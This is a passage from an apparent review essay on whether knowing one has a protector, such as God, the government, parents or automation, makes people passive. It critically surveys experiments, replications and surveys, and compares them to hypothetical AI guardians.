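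White's study is better evidence than the earlier ones, and it makes it fairly likely that there is a small effect on what believers say they would do. It doesn't show that they would actually do it. It also doesn't show that religious people take more risks than others, as White pointed out in a statement from York University (2023). Most of the risks were ones that a sensible person might take, so the extra willingness was not necessarily reckless.

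### Less striving and more restraint

Laurin had also studied whether reminders of God make people passive. With Aaron Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons, she reasoned that believing God controls what happens should give people less reason to work for a goal, while believing God sees everything should give them more reason to resist temptation. Medical Xpress' *Belief in god cuts two ways, study finds* (2011) reports that they tested this in six experiments with 353 students, whose average age was 19.

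In one experiment, engineering students did the scrambled-sentence puzzle and then made as many words as they could from a set of letters. The researchers told them a good score could help predict success as an engineer. Among students who thought outside forces could influence their careers, those whose puzzle contained religious words did worse. In another experiment, people who cared about healthy eating ate fewer biscuits after reading a passage about God. The team reported both effects in 2012, describing them as less active pursuit of goals and more resistance to temptation.

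The finding about effort comes from one of the few direct laboratory tests of whether a powerful protector makes people passive. If it is right, thinking about a protector's power can weaken people's ambition, while thinking about the same protector's watchfulness can strengthen their self-control. Believers in an all-seeing protector might then work less hard for promotion but also drink less.

However, the experiments were small and relied partly on the word puzzle that Laurin and White later called ineffective. No large preregistered replication appears to exist. Laurin also told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the results didn't depend on whether participants believed in God, and that even atheists reacted. She took this to mean that everyone has absorbed the idea of God from their culture. But atheists have no reason to expect God to look after their careers, so their reaction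 would be hard to explain as reliance on a protector.

Other experiments with religious words found something closer to the opposite. In one that The Journalist's Resource describes, participants did a difficult, tiring typing task and then tried to solve an impossible geometry puzzle. Those who had seen religious words kept trying for substantially longer. Persistence at an impossible puzzle is an odd measure of effort, but the result doesn't suggest that thinking about religion makes people give up.

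### Insurance and offerings in Ghana

Researchers can also test whether people treat God as a protector by giving them a different protector and seeing whether they rely on God less. *God Insures Those Who Pay?* (Auriol, Lassébie and colleagues, 2020) did this with members of a Pentecostal church in Accra. Pastors in this tradition often teach that God protects and enriches people who give generously.

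The researchers randomly enrolled some members in a funeral policy for free. If the member or a chosen relative died within a year, the policy would pay the family 1,000 cedis, about $265 at the time. A comparison group heard about the policy but didn't get it. Everyone then privately divided sums of a little less than a day's income between themselves and various recipients, knowing that one of their decisions, picked at random, would be carried out with real money.

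In the researchers' model, a member who believes in divine protection sees her chance of a loss as:

perceived chance = π − p(g)

Here π is the chance of a loss if she gives nothing, and p(g) is the reduction she expects in return for giving g. Suppose a death would cost her family 2,000 cedis, and she believes that giving 15 cedis lowers the chance of one this year by a percentage point. She then expects the gift to save her family 20 cedis on average, so it is worth making even if she gets no other satisfaction from it. If an insurance policy covers half the loss, the expected saving falls to 10 cedis, which is less than the gift costs, so she may not give. A member who gives purely out of devotion should give more when she is insured, because the policy makes her a little better off.

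Insured members gave about 6% less to their church than the comparison group, according to the researchers' summary in *God insures those who pay* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020). Gifts to a charity for street children and to a national prayer event fell by a similar proportion. A reduced need for the congregation's help, which 23% of participants had received at some point, might explain the smaller gifts to the church but not the others, since neither of those recipients would help a donor's family with a funeral. Auriol and colleagues conclude that members expected God to reward good deeds of any kind with protection.

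Part of the gap might instead come from the comparison group, whose members had just discussed death and then received no insurance. To check, the team included a third group that heard nothing about insurance. In 2015, the comparison group, which only heard about the policy, gave more to the church than the third group, which suggests that fear increased their giving. That difference didn't recur when the team repeated the experiment in 2019, but the effect of being insured did.

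During revival weeks, when churches hold daily services and raise a lot of money, the effect reversed and insured members gave more than uninsured ones. The team discovered this by accident among 122 participants in 2015 and confirmed it in a preregistered experiment in 2019. They propose that people absorbed in worship value giving for its own sake, so they give more when insurance makes them more secure.

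The Ghanaian results are stronger evidence than those from the word puzzles because they involve real money and were replicated. They show people cutting back slightly on one precaution after gaining another form of protection, much as a man on PrEP may stop using condoms. They also show that these believers don't think they will get God's help whatever they do. They pay for it, so belief in a protector makes them more active in at least this respect. A protector who helped everyone unconditionally would give people no such reason to make an effort.

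Auriol and colleagues suggest that trust in God may partly explain why poor people buy less insurance than economists expect. Only about 15% of the church members had any insurance beyond the national health scheme. If the others went without because they were counting on God, they were neglecting ordinary precautions, as critics of a known guardian fear people will. But the experiment measured how insurance affects reliance on God, not the reverse, and many of these members may have lacked the money or distrusted the insurers.

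## Experiments and surveys on personal control and trust in powerful protectors

The churchgoers in Accra relied slightly less on God once they had insurance. Some psychologists think people also substitute an outside protector's control for their own. According to compensatory control theory, people find it uncomfortable to think that events are random, so when they feel unable to control what happens to them, they put more faith in something powerful that can, such as God or the government.

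### Remembering a lack of control

The psychologist Aaron Kay and his colleagues tested the theory in *God and the Government* (2008). In their first experiment, some participants described a recent pleasant event they had no control over, and others described one they had controlled completely. The events had to be pleasant so that a bad mood couldn't explain the results. Everyone then rated how much they thought God, or some other nonhuman being, controlled events in the universe. Those who had recalled a lack of control gave higher ratings. The difference disappeared when the questions presented God as a creator, which suggests that people wanted someone in charge and not just religious comfort.

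In another experiment, lowering people's sense of control made them defend their country's social and political system more strongly. A survey of 67 nations also linked low personal control with support for government control, though people may instead feel less in control because the state already decides so much for them. *On the belief in God* (2008) reports a related experiment with 47 people, in which anxiety strengthened belief in a controlling God only among those whose sense of control the researchers had lowered.

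The first experiment had only nine people in each group. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, calculated that a study of that size had a 12 to 17% chance of detecting the effect, even if the effect was as large as related research suggested. When such a small study does find an effect, it usually overestimates the size, because only a large difference can reach statistical significance.

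### The same experiment with 829 people

Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the first experiment as a registered report, with 438 people in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans who had recalled a lack of control averaged 3.37 for belief in a controlling God, and those who had recalled being in control averaged 3.20. Among the Dutch, contrary to the prediction, those who had recalled a lack of control averaged lower, at 2.55 compared with 2.76.

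After accounting for how religious participants were, the team found that the American results were about 11 times more likely if the memory task had no effect than if it had the predicted effect, and the Dutch results about 5 times more likely. Religious Americans showed no sign of reacting more than others, but the Dutch data were inconclusive on this point.

The memory task also didn't change how much control people felt they had over their lives, so the experiment never created the feeling of lacking control that is supposed to strengthen belief. This is unsurprising, given that one American asked to recall an event beyond his control wrote about a neighbour quietly paying for dinner, which few people would find threatening. The result therefore doesn't refute the theory, and someone who has just lost her job might react differently.

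But it does undermine the original experiment, which used the same task. In 2008 Kay and his colleagues had checked that the task worked in a separate pilot study, because they reasoned that people in the main experiment would recover their sense of control by affirming their belief in God, and a later question about control would miss the effect. Such a recovery can't explain the new result, because belief in God didn't rise either. Michiel van Elk, who co-wrote the replication, had already found with Paul Lodder in seven experiments that this and similar tasks did not reliably lower people's sense of control.

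Earlier attempts had mostly supported the theory. When Hoogeveen and colleagues combined them with the original, the average effect was fairly large, but most of the attempts had fewer than 50 participants and the results varied widely. The replication is better evidence about this task than those studies are. FORRT, the online atlas of replications, lists no other replication of the 2008 paper, so the paper's experiments on government seem to have had less scrutiny.

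### Why the survey result doesn't settle the cause

The replication also asked participants how much control they felt they had over their lives. Americans who felt less in control tended to believe more strongly in a controlling God. Bayesian Spectacles' *Compensatory Control and Religious Beliefs*, a summary by two of the replication's authors, gives the correlation as −0.144, with a margin of error from −0.210 to −0.078. This is a rank correlation, and it means that of two Americans who differed on both questions, the one who felt less in control would be the stronger believer about 57% of the time. The Dutch correlation was almost exactly zero.

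The American result fits the theory, but it would look the same if belief came first. A woman who thinks everything follows God's plan has good reason to say she isn't the director of her own life, even if she has never felt helpless. Hoogeveen and colleagues mention this possibility and suggest that belief and low personal control may reinforce each other. Illness or poverty could also reduce people's control over their lives and lead them to religion for other reasons, such as the help and company of a congregation. The experiment could have separated these explanations, but it failed to make participants feel less in control.

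If belief does come first, then trusting a powerful protector makes people feel less in control, which is closer to what critics of a known guardian fear. But these people might still work as hard as before. The Kenyan villagers who expected twelve years of payments felt less in control than people in villages that got no payments, yet they started more businesses.

### Faith in God and faith in government

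In *For God (or) country* (2010), Kay and other colleagues argued that God and government meet the same need for order and can substitute for each other. They called the relation "hydraulic" because faith in one should rise when control by the other seems to fall. Scientific American's *In God We Trust* describes their survey of Malaysian university students two weeks before and two weeks after the 2008 general election. According to Kellogg Insight's *Government or God?* (2010), an article from a co-author's business school, the students believed more strongly in a controlling God before the election, when the government seemed less stable. In another study, people supported the government more if they had been led to believe that scientists thought God was unlikely to intervene in the world.

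The Malaysian result depends on a comparison over time, so anything else that changed during those four weeks could have affected it. The study about scientists avoids that problem, but a single opinion given just after reading a text is weak evidence of a lasting change in what people rely on. The insurance experiment in Accra is better evidence of substitution, though the effect was small.

Comparisons between countries also fit the idea that a secure life weakens religion. Anthony Gill and Erik Lundsgaarde (2004) found that people went to church less in countries that spent more on welfare. According to Hoogeveen and colleagues, Stijn Ruiter and Frank van Tubergen found that political and material security, along with religious upbringing, partly explained differences in religious attendance across 60 countries. They thought great inequality and a strong religious history could explain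 why the United States is so religious for a rich country. In the Netherlands, which has a stronger welfare system, only 12% of people regularly attended church in 2015.

None of this shows that welfare makes people lose their faith. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2006) found that religious people tend to want less social insurance, so religious countries may vote for smaller welfare states. Churches also provide schooling and charity, and families that no longer need this help may stop attending without changing their beliefs. Even if a welfare state does replace God as people's protector, they might be just as active as before.

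### Leaving hard problems to the government

In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), Shepherd and Kay studied people who felt unable to understand a problem. They proposed that such people feel dependent on the government, come to trust it more, and then avoid information that might disturb that trust.

In their first experiment, 48 students read about two obscure energy technologies in either plain or technical language. Those who read the technical version trusted the authorities more to manage the technologies, averaging 6.3 out of 9, compared with 5.4 for those who read the plain version. A second experiment, on biofuel, showed a similar rise in trust and in feelings of dependence on the government.

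The next two studies were about avoiding information. In one, 163 Americans read that the country had either 40 or 240 years of oil left. People who found energy policy complicated were more inclined to avoid bad news about oil, but only if they had read that it would last only 40 years. In the other, 197 people read a simple or a complicated account of the economy and then rated headlines for articles they might have to read. Among those hit hardest by the recession, the complicated account reduced interest in negative and vague headlines, but not in positive ones. Shepherd and Kay think these people were protecting their trust in the government, but the participants may just have wanted to avoid depressing news they could do nothing about.

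The last experiment came closest to measuring passivity. After reading one of the two accounts of the economy, 58 Canadians ticked the options that were possible for them on a list of 18 ways to get through the recession, such as babysitting or growing food.

| Measure | Simple account | Complicated account |
|---|---|---|
| Actions ticked, out of 18 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Felt dependence on the government (1 to 9) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
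| Trust in the government (1 to 9) | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Wish to avoid economic news (1 to 7) | 2.4 | 3.1 |

Shepherd and Kay fitted these answers into a chain from helplessness to dependence, then to trust, then to avoidance. But they randomly assigned only the text, so they inferred the order of the later steps from correlations between answers. Several results in the five studies barely reached statistical significance, and no independent team appears to have published a direct replication. Shepherd's doctoral thesis, *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, reports seven studies of the same chain, but they aren't an independent check.

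If the chain is real, people feel helpless before they start to trust the government, so trust can't be what made them tick fewer actions. The last step, from trust to avoiding information, is more worrying when people know they have a guardian. People who avoid learning about a danger because someone else is handling it would be less able to notice if the guardian made a mistake.

### Thinking about God and taking advice from AI

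In 2023 Karataş and Cutright reported eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people, in which those who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* lists films, dental treatments and romantic partners among the choices. Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. They also found support in data from 21 countries on the use of automated investment advice.

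In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments and found no significant effect. According to FORRT, the correlation between thinking about God and relying on AI was between 0.00 and 0.03 in four of them, which accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation in people's reliance on AI. Moore and colleagues followed the original procedures closely, but they did not attempt the other three experiments and could not explain why their results differed.

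Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, argued that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI. Both explanations are plausible, especially as opinions of AI were changing quickly. But after a failed replication, one can nearly always find some difference between the original participants and the new ones, so both explanations need testing in a new experiment. For now, there is little reason to believe that a short reminder of God makes people trust AI. The large replications likewise found no clear effect of such reminders on risk-taking.

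It is also unclear whether faith in God and trust in AI replace each other. In an experiment with 1,400 people reported in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), reading about advances in AI lowered religious conviction more than reading about other scientific advances did. This fits the hydraulic idea that one replaces the other. But *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* (2024) describes more religious people as more willing to trust AI. Zheng (2026), in *In God We Trust In AI We Ask*, suggests that religion may encourage humility and openness to wisdom, which could make believers more willing to take moral advice from AI.

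Recent studies give little support to compensatory control theory's prediction that people who feel powerless will be drawn to a powerful AI. In *Feeling powerful and less emotional* (2026), making people feel more powerful reduced their aversion to AI in medical services. The alternative was a human doctor, so people who felt less powerful may have been looking for a protector and found the doctor more convincing. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* (2026) found that students who thought AI made them more capable trusted and depended on it more, while those who felt threatened by it did so less. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* (2026) cites research in which anxiety about AI weakened people's sense of control and contributed to resistance. These studies concern tools and services that people can refuse, and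 none tested whether lowering people's sense of control over their lives changes their trust in an AI that would keep them safe.

### Does trust in a protector make people passive?

According to compensatory control theory, people who lack control come to trust a protector. Critics of a known guardian claim that people become passive when they know they have a protector. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. For example, a patient who can't remove her own tumour has good reason to trust a surgeon, but having a surgeon isn't what makes her unable to operate.

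The theory suggests that if people can satisfy the same need with their own control or with someone else's, a guardian that supplied a great deal of control might leave them less interested in having any themselves. In one of the 2008 experiments, Kay and his colleagues tested something like the reverse. When they cast doubt on the usefulness of outside systems of control, people felt more in control themselves. But this feeling was an illusion, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone tried harder.

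People who trust a system can still be active. Someone who trusts the government, for example, may campaign for it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*, Kay distinguishes defending a system from acquiescing in it, and calls the defence "pro-active".

The most direct evidence here comes from *Outsourcing punishment to God* (Laurin, Shariff and colleagues, 2012), which studied whether people will accept a personal loss to punish someone who breaks the rules. Religious people generally punished more, but belief in a powerful God who intervenes in the world made people punish less, apparently because they felt less responsible for doing it. Critics of a guardian predict this kind of withdrawal. The finding comes from some of the same researchers whose other work on God and control has failed to replicate, so it needs an independent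 test. It also concerns only one task that the protector is supposed to perform, and people who leave punishment to God may still work hard at everything else.

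## Studies of overprotected children and of secure ones

To a small child, a parent is a protector who is far stronger, knows far more and usually means well. (The AI researcher Stuart Russell has compared an advanced AI's position to a parent's.) Children also live with this protector for years, whereas people in laboratory studies of God or the government think about one for a few minutes. Some psychologists have found that heavily protected children are more anxious and give up sooner, while others have found that children explore more when they can rely on a parent.

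Both findings can be true, because parents protect children in different ways. Suppose a girl struggles with the zip on her coat. Her father can stay close and help if she asks, or he can do up the zip himself. She can count on him equally either way, but she finds out whether she can do it herself only if he waits.

### When an adult takes over

Julia Leonard and her colleagues (2021) studied the second kind of help in *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over*. They first watched parents and children work on difficult puzzles. Parents who took over more often also described their children as less persistent, but they may have stepped in because their children gave up easily. So the team ran an experiment in which a researcher took over a hard puzzle and finished it for some preschool children, but let others work on it themselves. On the next hard task, the children whose puzzle she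 had finished gave up sooner than the others.

This is good evidence that taking over can make a child passive, at least for a few minutes. The children may have concluded that the adult would finish the next task too, or that she thought they couldn't do it. Neither belief would necessarily last. In *Over-engaged parenting and science achievement in early childhood*, Leonard and Shachnai list the long-term effects on persistence and achievement among the questions they are still studying.

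They also report that parents take over more when they think a child is learning little from a task. In experiments at children's museums, the team used cover stories to change how much parents thought their child could learn from a task. Describing getting dressed as a chance to learn cut takeovers by nearly half, according to a 2025 paper by Reut Shachnai, Leonard and others. So caring parents don't inevitably take over, and may hold back if they see what the child would gain by struggling.

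### Overparenting and mental health

Psychologists call it "overparenting" or "helicopter parenting" when parents control, protect and help a child more than suits the child's age. *Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring's Mental Health* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 44 studies of 21,607 people. Overparenting had small correlations with depression (0.20) and anxiety (0.16). With a correlation of 0.20, about 56% of the more overprotected half of people would have above-average depression scores, compared with 44% of the less overprotected half.

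The same analysis found that overprotected people were very slightly more satisfied with their lives (a correlation of 0.09). Hu and colleagues suggest that some children experience close involvement as warmth or support, particularly in East Asian families.

McCoy, Dimler and Rodrigues (2024) combined studies of young adults and linked helicopter parenting to more anxiety and depression and to lower self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can succeed at what she tries. Low self-efficacy is closer to passivity than anxiety or depression is. *A Systematic Review of “Helicopter Parenting” and Its Relationship With Anxiety* offers an explanation from self-determination theory, which holds that people need to make their own choices and to feel competent. A parent who decides everything may keep a child from meeting either need.

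About 83% of the studies that Hu and colleagues combined measured parenting and mental health at the same time, and about 86% included young adults. In many such studies, the same student describes both her parents and her own mood. If she is depressed, she may find her mother's daily phone calls intrusive, while a happier sister describes the same calls as friendly. This difference in perception alone would produce a correlation between reported parenting and mood.

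### Whether anxious children attract protection

A parent may also be overprotective because the child is already anxious. Kenneth Rubin and his colleagues (1999) followed children from age two to four. Parents who thought their child was shy at two encouraged independence less at four, but encouraging independence less at two did not predict a shyer child at four.

Jennifer Hudson and her colleagues (2009) tested this more directly by having mothers help other people's children prepare a speech. The mothers were more involved when the child had an anxiety disorder. Since they had no history with these children, the children's behaviour must have prompted at least some of the extra help.

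Twin studies support the same conclusion. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if mothers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the children's inherited traits are probably influencing how they are treated. The mother's own genes can't explain the difference, because both twins in a pair have the same mother. Thalia Eley and her colleagues (2010) watched mothers do a drawing task with 530 eight-year-old twins. Genetic differences between the children explained much of the variation in how controlling the mothers were, and genes also explained much of the link between a mother's control and a child's anxiety. The researchers concluded that anxious children tend to elicit control.

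Parents and children also share genes, so a nervous mother might both hover and pass on her nervousness genetically. Eley and colleagues (2015) studied the families of Swedish twins. A child is as closely related genetically to her mother's identical twin as to her mother, which lets researchers separate the effect of genes from the effect of living with an anxious parent. Eley's team found that anxiety passed from parents to adolescents mainly through the environment. That makes shared genes a less likely explanation, though the study measured parents' anxiety, not overprotection.

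There is also some evidence that overprotection harms children. Nicole Perry and her colleagues (2018) followed 422 children from age two to age ten. Those whose mothers were more controlling during play at two had more trouble managing their emotions and impulses at five, and children who had this trouble at five had more emotional and school problems at ten. Toddlers who were already difficult might explain both the mothers' control and the later problems, but an experiment avoids this possibility. Annemieke de Wilde and Ronald Rapee (2008) asked some mothers to be very controlling while their child prepared a speech, and others to leave the child to it. When the children later gave another speech alone, those whose mothers had been controlling were more anxious. This pilot study included only 26 children, however.

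A treatment trial by Eli Lebowitz and his colleagues (2020) is more informative about real families. They randomly assigned 124 children with anxiety disorders either to therapy or to a programme in which only their parents met the therapist. The parents learned to stop, for example, answering for the child or sleeping beside her, and to tell her that they understood her fear and believed she could cope. Anxiety fell about as much in both groups. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the children may have improved anyway. Still, it suggests that parents can stop giving unnecessary help while remaining supportive.

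Overparenting and anxiety probably influence each other. If so, the correlations of 0.16 and 0.20 partly reflect anxiety that came before the overparenting, and probably overstate the harm overparenting does.

### Children in safety gear

Research on overparenting is mostly about passivity, but safety gear can be used to test whether protection makes children bolder. For *Understanding children's injury-risk behavior* (2007), Barbara Morrongiello and her colleagues filmed children aged 7 to 12 running an obstacle course with hazards. Each child ran it once in safety gear and once without, in opposite directions to reduce the effect of practice. In gear, the children ran faster and had more falls, trips and collisions. The gear made the most difference to the behavior of children who liked thrills and new sensations.

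The gear might have made the children clumsier, which could explain the extra trips. But clumsiness should have slowed them down, so their faster times are better evidence that they took more risk. The researchers counted falls and collisions as reckless behaviour. The children may not have been reckless in the sense used for the builder who doesn't check for cables, since the gear made a fall less painful and nobody else bore the consequences.

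In another study, Morrongiello, Lasenby and Walpole asked children what they would do in imaginary situations. The children said they would take more risks in every situation when wearing protective gear, with no significant difference by age or sex. Some said the gear would protect them from serious injury, which is ordinary risk compensation. Others believed it would prevent any injury at all, the same kind of mistake pedestrians seem to make about painted crossings. The children also thought the gear made them more competent, so part of their boldness came from confidence in themselves.

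*Risk-compensation behavior in children* (2006), however, found no link between protective equipment and risk-taking after adjusting for age, sex, personality and type of activity. Researchers interviewed 394 children aged 8 to 18 who had come to a Montreal emergency department after an injury. Of these, 235 had been using protective equipment and 159 had not.

Two biases could have skewed this comparison in opposite directions. As in the studies of cyclists, caution among the wearers may have hidden some compensation, even after the adjustment for personality. But if equipment prevents many injuries, the wearers who still ended up in hospital should include unusually many who had done something dangerous. The study found no difference, even though this second bias would make wearers look bolder than they are.

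The obstacle course study is better evidence about cause because it compared each child's behaviour with and without gear. The hospital interviews are closer to daily life, but they relied on what injured children were willing to say about their own behaviour. Children probably take somewhat more risk just after putting on gear. Neither study measured whether this added risk offsets much of the gear's benefit.

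### Risky play

Some researchers think parents harm children by keeping them from risky play, such as climbing high trees or play-fighting. Ellen Sandseter and Leif Kennair (2011) proposed that children lose their natural fears by exposing themselves to a little more height or speed each time. On this view, a child who never climbs will stay more afraid of heights than she needs to be.

A long-running study of children in Dunedin, New Zealand, gives this some support. Richie Poulton and his colleagues (1998) found that people who were not afraid of heights at 18 had been more likely to hurt themselves in a fall between ages 5 and 9. If bad experiences created the fear, they should have been less likely to. But fearless children probably climb more and therefore fall more, so the finding doesn't show that climbing cured anyone's fear.

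Helen Dodd and her colleagues (2022) surveyed 417 parents in one sample and 1,919 in another about their children aged 5 to 11. Children who spent more time in adventurous play had slightly fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression, but this may be because anxious children avoid such play. Mariana Brussoni and her colleagues (2015) reviewed 21 papers on risky outdoor play and found mostly positive effects, most often on physical activity, but called for better studies.

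Victoria Farmer and her colleagues (2017) ran a randomised trial in 16 New Zealand schools. Half relaxed their playground rules, allowed more rough play and put out loose objects such as tyres. Two years later, children in these schools were happier at school than those in the other schools. They also reported more pushing and shoving but were less likely to tell a teacher about it. They may have learned to sort out quarrels themselves, or they may have stopped expecting teachers to act. The schools changed several things at once, so the loose objects may have mattered more than the added risk.

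The evidence therefore supports giving children more freedom in the playground, but nobody has shown that a childhood without risky play produces timid adults. The children in these schools still had teachers nearby, but the teachers stopped them less often.

### A mother in the corner of the room

John Bowlby's attachment theory predicts nearly the opposite of what critics of a known guardian expect. According to *A Secure Base for Entrepreneurship*, Bowlby thought that people who are confident of getting support when they need it are free to explore, socialise and play, while those who doubt it have to keep watching for danger or looking for their protector.

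The best-known evidence comes from the "strange situation", a test in which a baby about a year old is brought into an unfamiliar room, meets a stranger and is twice separated briefly from its mother. *Individual Differences in Strange-Situational Behaviour of One-Year-Olds* (Ainsworth, Bell and Stayton, 1969) describes eight episodes, most of them three minutes long. At first the mother puts the baby down near some toys and sits in a chair without joining in. A stranger enters, and the mother slips out. She later returns, settles the baby and leaves again. The baby is then alone until the stranger comes back, followed by the mother.

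Ainsworth and Bell (1970) reported in *Attachment, Exploration, and Separation* that 56 babies explored more when their mother was in the room than when she was away. While she was away, they cried and searched for her. The episodes with and without her always came in the same order, so the babies might have explored less later on partly because they were tired or bored with the toys. But their crying and searching make it likely that her absence mattered.

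The babies left alone still had protection, because two observers were watching through a one-way window. But the babies didn't know this, so it could not encourage them to play, just as a secret deposit guarantee would not stop a bank run.

James Sorce and Robert Emde (1981) had some mothers of 15-month-olds read a newspaper while their child played, and had others pay attention to the child. The children whose mothers read explored less, although their mothers were just as close. They seem to have needed a sign that their mother would respond, as well as her presence.

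Babies varied a great deal. Ainsworth and colleagues had also visited 23 of the families at home every three weeks, for about four hours per visit. Babies who used their mother as a secure base tended to have mothers who responded sensitively to them. The others tended to have mothers who rejected them, or who sometimes interfered with them and sometimes ignored them. A few were so passive that they could not use their mother as a base even before she left. The researchers developed their categories partly from these same babies, which made a neat pattern easier to find. When Marianne De Wolff and Marinus van IJzendoorn (1997) combined later studies, the correlation between a mother's sensitivity and her child's security was 0.24, similar to the modest link between overparenting and depression.

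Dymphna van den Boom (1994) tested the effect of responsiveness in a randomised trial of 100 irritable babies from poor Dutch families. Half the mothers received home visits that taught them to notice and respond to their baby's signals. Their babies later explored more, cried less and were more often securely attached than the other babies. The visits probably changed several aspects of the mothers' behaviour, but the trial is still the strongest evidence in this section that a more dependable protector can cause more exploration.

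It is less clear whether prompt help teaches babies to ask for more of it. Silvia Bell and Mary Ainsworth (1972) followed 26 babies and found that those whose mothers responded promptly to crying cried less later in the year. But when Van IJzendoorn and Frans Hubbard (2000) repeated the study with 50 families, babies whose mothers ignored more of their crying went on to cry less often. Their result fits moral hazard better, if we count crying as an easy way to get help. But babies whose mothers ignore them may also stop crying because they have given up rather than learned to cope.

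### Dependable partners

The psychologist Brooke Feeney looked for a similar effect in adults. In *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), she argued that people become more self-sufficient when their partner accepts that they sometimes need help. She combined couples' reports with laboratory observations of how they behaved together. She also varied the help that partners gave during a task meant for one person, and followed couples for six months to see how much they pursued goals on their own. In both studies, people with more accepting partners were more independent.

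Feeney could assign people help on a task, but she had to study them with the partners they already had. Independence may make a partner more accepting, because it is easy to be patient with someone who seldom needs help. In the six-month follow-up, acceptance came before some of the independent behaviour, but people who were independent at the end may already have been independent at the start.

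Gráinne Fitzsimons and Eli Finkel (2011) found an effect in the other direction. Women who had just thought about how their partner helped them with health and fitness planned to put less effort into those goals. In another experiment, students who thought about how their partner helped with their studies put off an academic task for longer. The experiments were small, and they used brief reminders similar to those whose effects have often failed to replicate in studies of God.

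If both results hold up, the kind of help may explain the difference. A man whose wife will comfort him if his business fails still has to run it, but if she also does his accounts, he has less reason to learn to do them himself. Nobody has tested this by giving the same people both kinds of help.

### From a parent to a guardian

A guardian who is available appears to have a different effect from one who interferes. In the studies of takeovers and overparenting, the parent or researcher did things the child could have tried alone. In the strange situation, the mother sat in a chair and did nothing until the baby needed her. Those babies also knew their protector was there, so knowing this can't be enough to make children passive. Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator, which makes the rules and supplies every invention, is more like the parent who takes over. A guardian that everyone knew about,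 but that stepped in only when people could not cope, would be more like the mother in the chair.

Even that guardian would sometimes have to interfere, since preventing a nuclear war means overruling whoever wants to start one. But a father who grabs a toddler running towards a road isn't overparenting, because the child can't learn from being hit by a lorry. How much harm interference does probably depends on what people could have managed or learned without it.

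The comparison with children has limits. A baby's fear at being left alone in a strange room may be largely instinctive, and an adult who has never met a guardian feels no such fear without one. A guardian's presence might therefore give adults less courage than it gives babies. Adults also already have many of the skills that an overprotected child never learns, though they could lose them through disuse.

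Unneeded help might also do more harm as children get older. In the analysis by Hu and colleagues, the correlation between overparenting and anxiety was 0.18 among adults and 0.11 among adolescents. But the two figures come from different studies, and parents who still overparent a 22-year-old may be unusual in other ways.

Parents also expect their children to need them less each year, and children know that they will have to manage alone one day. People under a permanent guardian would never expect to manage alone, and even under Goertzel's Nanny, most would die before its 200 years ended.

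## Studies of people protected or assisted by machines

An adult who leaves a task to a machine gets no more practice at it than a child whose father always does up her zip. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what this means in factories and power stations. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over if something goes wrong. She can't stay good at controlling the plant by hand if she hardly ever does it, and when she does have to take over, the situation is probably unusual and difficult. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the best-trained operators. (The next section but one considers what would happen if a guardian failed.)

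Watching a reliable machine is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Psychologists call it automation complacency when people check a machine less carefully because it usually works.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) studied complacency with a simple flight simulator. Participants did two tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between more and less reliable. As with constructive ambiguity about bailouts, unpredictable protection made people more careful, but they also had to do more of the work themselves. Participants who only had to watch the gauges noticed failures well, so the others may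 have neglected the gauges because they had more pressing things to do.

### Cars that warn and cars that steer

Some car safety systems only warn the driver or brake in an emergency. Others steer and control the speed for miles at a time, so the driver has much less to do.

Researchers at the University of Michigan lent 108 people cars with crash warnings for about six weeks and kept the warnings off at first for comparison. With the warnings on, drivers strayed out of their lane about half as often and used their indicators more. They didn't spend more time on other activities while driving, but they followed the car in front slightly more closely.

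Crash records also suggest that warnings do more good than harm. Jessica Cicchino (2017), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 27% fewer rear-end crashes in cars with collision warnings than in similar cars without them, and 50% fewer in cars that also braked automatically. These figures already reflect any extra risks the drivers took.

Results are less encouraging when the car steers. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a month-long study of 20 volunteers. Some had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and others had Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in its lane. After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving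 manually. Cruise control alone had a smaller effect.

Drivers may also go faster when a machine assists them. Samuel Monfort and his IIHS colleagues found that 40 drivers were 24% more likely to break the speed limit on motorways when using cruise control or Pilot Assist than when driving manually. The researchers looked only at free-flowing traffic, but the drivers chose when to switch the systems on and may have done so when they already meant to drive fast.

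### Reminders to pay attention

Carmakers try to keep drivers alert with reminders. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports two more month-long studies. In one, 29 people drove a Volvo with one of three versions of its partial automation software. Two of the three groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group had improved attention reminders, according to CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*. Its drivers did not become more distracted, but they were distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. The researchers couldn't say whether the software caused the differences between the groups.

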